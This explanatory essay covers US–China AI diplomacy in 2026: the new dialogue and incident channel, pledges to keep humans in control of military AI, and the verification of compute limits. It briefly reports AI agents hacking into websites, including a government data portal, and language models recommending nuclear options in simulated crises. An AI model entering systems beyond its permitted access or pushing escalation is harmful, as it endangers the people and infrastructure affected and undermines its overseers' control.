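Experts have had more practice at these conversations than officials. In a Track II dialogue, experts from rival countries talk without officially representing their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, have issued several joint statements. At a meeting in Venice, participants named verification as a possible area for joint research. The Tsinghua centre CISS and its American partners have compared the two sides' AI vocabulary. None of these experts can commit a government, but officials who want to define an "AI incident" can build on their work.

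AI was first on the agenda of a US–China presidential summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. In May 2024, officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva and planned more. That month, both countries and about 30 others also contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety.

The best-known result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Some accounts, including one by Bucknall and colleagues, say the two countries also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. But the quoted words cover only the decision to use the weapons, so they would allow a military to use AI to detect a missile launch or recommend a response, as long as a person decided what to do.

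That gap matters because a person can base a decision on a machine's mistake. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes a false, AI-written intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during American military action against Iran. It also cites research in which some language models, including one of DeepSeek's, tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

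### The September agreement

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency".

The summit produced two commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI, while Beijing called it the China–US AI Dialogue. The White House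 said the leaders had agreed to use the American term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Separately, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, CBS News reported. The memorandum could matter as much for AI safety as the new channel, because a dangerous mistake by a military AI system would probably cause a military crisis first.

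None of this limits what either country may build, and the agreement has no way to check or enforce compliance. War on the Rocks classifies it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid misunderstandings. Arms control, by contrast, restricts what each side may have or do.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (cited in Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump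 as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

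Some warships have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly. A promise to keep people involved in "any military decisions" might forbid these guns, while a promise about "major military actions" probably would not. It is also unclear whether "involved" means that a person must choose the target, approve the machine's choice, or only be able to stop it.

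No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with the agreement but doesn't mention the military. In late November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It may be a useful statement of intent, but officers in the two armies could read it very differently.

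Trump was vague about safeguards as well. He said that he and Xi thought having them, "at least on a minimal basis", was positive. Asked by a reporter what this meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

Press accounts of Shenzhen don't mention a formal session of the Dialogue, a working incident channel or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected. Officials may have made progress in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but the public arguments before then have been about Chinese business regulations and rare earths, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

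### What an incident channel needs

In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if one country's agents entered sensitive infrastructure in the other. He thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

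A channel for such cases needs a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the definition would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Staff may overlook a serious report among many minor ones if the definition is too broad, or hear nothing until a crisis has begun if it is too narrow. A workable rule might cover any AI system that, without a person's instruction, enters a network controlling power, water, hospitals or weapons in the other country.

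Governments can report only the AI incidents they know about. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private. Each government would therefore need its own companies to report incidents to it quickly, and the two governments would need to agree on what to pass on.

The channel also needs staff at both ends who are on duty at all hours, understand the technology and can reach senior officials. The Soviet and American governments set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1987 they agreed to add permanent centres in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to computer security. By mid-November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen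 after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In September it was also unclear which incidents would count, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two sides should also agree in advance how to respond to a warning. For example, the country that receives it could promise to acknowledge it within an hour, and the country that sent it could promise to shut the system down and hand over its records.

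Those records would make the warning easier to believe. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think there is a 20% chance that it got there by accident. A message then arrives from Washington saying that it was an accident. If the United States would always send this message after a real accident, but would also send it in half of all deliberate attacks, the chance of an accident rises only to 33%:

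0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

If it would send a false message in only one attack in twenty, the chance rises to 83%:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

A message with hard-to-fake evidence, such as a detailed log of the agent's actions, is more like the second case. But the log might reveal how the agent got in, so both governments need to decide beforehand what they are willing to share.

Hotlines can be useful even between rivals. The United States used its hotline with the Soviet Union to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, when the two countries supported opposing sides. In October 2016, President Obama used the same system to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

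### Whether anyone could verify a limit

A limit on AI development is harder to agree on than a hotline, because a country that keeps to it could fall behind one that cheats. David Sacks opposed a slowdown agreement in September 2026 partly because he thought nobody could verify it. He predicted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that China would race ahead during a pause, and called the fears about AI "a panic".

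Sacks accepts some promises that are hard to check. In May he had called talks with China worthwhile but limited, and cited the 2024 nuclear understanding as an earlier success, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Neither country can easily see whether people or machines make the decisions in the other's nuclear command, but both have a strong reason to keep that promise because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. They would be more tempted to break a promise to develop AI more slowly.

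Verification doesn't have to be perfect to remove that temptation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4. Suppose the other side has a chance *p* of catching a cheat in time and then races too. Cheating is worth, on average:

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

If complying is worth 3 to a country and racing alone is worth 4, cheating is worth less than complying when *p*, the chance that inspectors catch a violation, is above one-third. Inspectors could therefore miss six violations in ten and still deter cheating. If racing alone is worth 10, because it might bring a decisive strategic advantage, cheating is worth 10 − 9*p*, and inspectors need to catch at least 78% of violations.

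The more a country could gain by cheating on an agreement, the stronger verification must be. People who think rivals always catch up within months can accept fairly weak checks, while those who think a short lead could decide the future need very strong ones. Sacks's remarks support both views, since he has called the fear of one dominant model far-fetched but has also warned that every month counts.

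Harvard's Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. Computing power is the most promising thing to check, because training a large model takes many chips for a long time. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer would need about 320,000 chips to exceed the limit in 90 days. At roughly one kilowatt each, they would use 320 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide.

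But a patient developer could take a year and use only 80,000 chips. Better training methods would also let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limit, so the two governments would have to keep lowering it. Knowing where the chips are isn't enough either, because the operator of a declared data centre could claim to be serving customers while secretly training a model.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) divides verification methods into those that need no permission from the other side, such as looking for large data centres in satellite photographs, and those that need both countries to take part, such as inspections or devices attached to chips. It also describes how governments might combine these methods after a serious warning incident. Bucknall and colleagues find that the technology for verifying computing power is still at an early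 stage. It would have to resist physical tampering, and they suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a backup. American sales records will also reveal less about China's computing power as China makes more of its own chips.

Sacks is therefore right that the two countries could not reliably verify a broad limit today. But this is a reason to develop better verification methods as well as to delay a treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this helped the two governments make progress on arms control despite their intense rivalry.

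Limits on AI would be harder to verify than a ban on nuclear tests, because an underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the test site, while a training run looks much like a data centre's ordinary work. War on the Rocks adds that AI has many civilian uses, that governments don't want to reveal what their systems can do, and that nobody knows how large the military benefits will be. Even nuclear arms control is in decline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

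Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to argue against an agreement on AI. Five countries had recognised nuclear arsenals when the treaty took effect, and four more have built the bomb since. The article gives most of the credit for preventing further spread to American promises to defend allies, not to the treaty. This is a fair reason not to expect a treaty to stop every country from building dangerous AI, but it is weaker evidence about a deal between the two leading powers, which would be more like the American–Soviet limits on weapons both sides already had.

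### Whether accusations and race talk got in the way

The governments founded the Dialogue in the same month that American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation and Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. Chinese ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead.

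The two governments agreed to talk despite accusations and language about an AI race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to approve discussions because he believes the United States has a large lead. If so, confidence about winning may sometimes help diplomacy, and fear of losing would make it harder.

China also has reasons to keep talking that are unrelated to AI safety. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Beijing needs to stop American export controls from escalating, and sees its relationship with Trump as the best way to do so. This makes the Dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. The two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and China has threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. Voluntary arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under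 a European agreement.

Rivalry may have kept the agreement narrow, though it did not block it. After the September summit, Trump said that he would rather not integrate with China on AI and that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He accused others of wanting to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". But he also dislikes regulation at home, so he might have refused limits even if China had no AI industry.

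### Exchanging information without limiting development

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither government has moved in that direction. VOA reported that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit. After Amodei's call in September to slow down, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition". He called for joint work on AI but offered no limit on China's development. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

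The two governments can still exchange a good deal of information without slowing their AI development. Neither country loses its place in the competition by warning the other about a runaway agent, and agreeing on what counts as an incident doesn't help either one build a better model. Distrust of China's promises is a weaker objection to these exchanges because they don't require the United States to restrain its own development in return.

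Sharing testing methods needs more care. The exchange that Bessent described falls under evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. Officials could begin with procedures that reveal little, such as when a developer should test a model and who should see the results. They could also compare tests for whether a model obeys an instruction to stop. Detailed test questions about weapons or hacking could remain secret.

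Such exchanges might lead to some restraint even without a treaty. If both countries used the same test and an American model failed it, the American government would have a clearer reason to ask the developer to wait. But the delay would still hurt the developer, which would have no assurance that a Chinese competitor would also wait.
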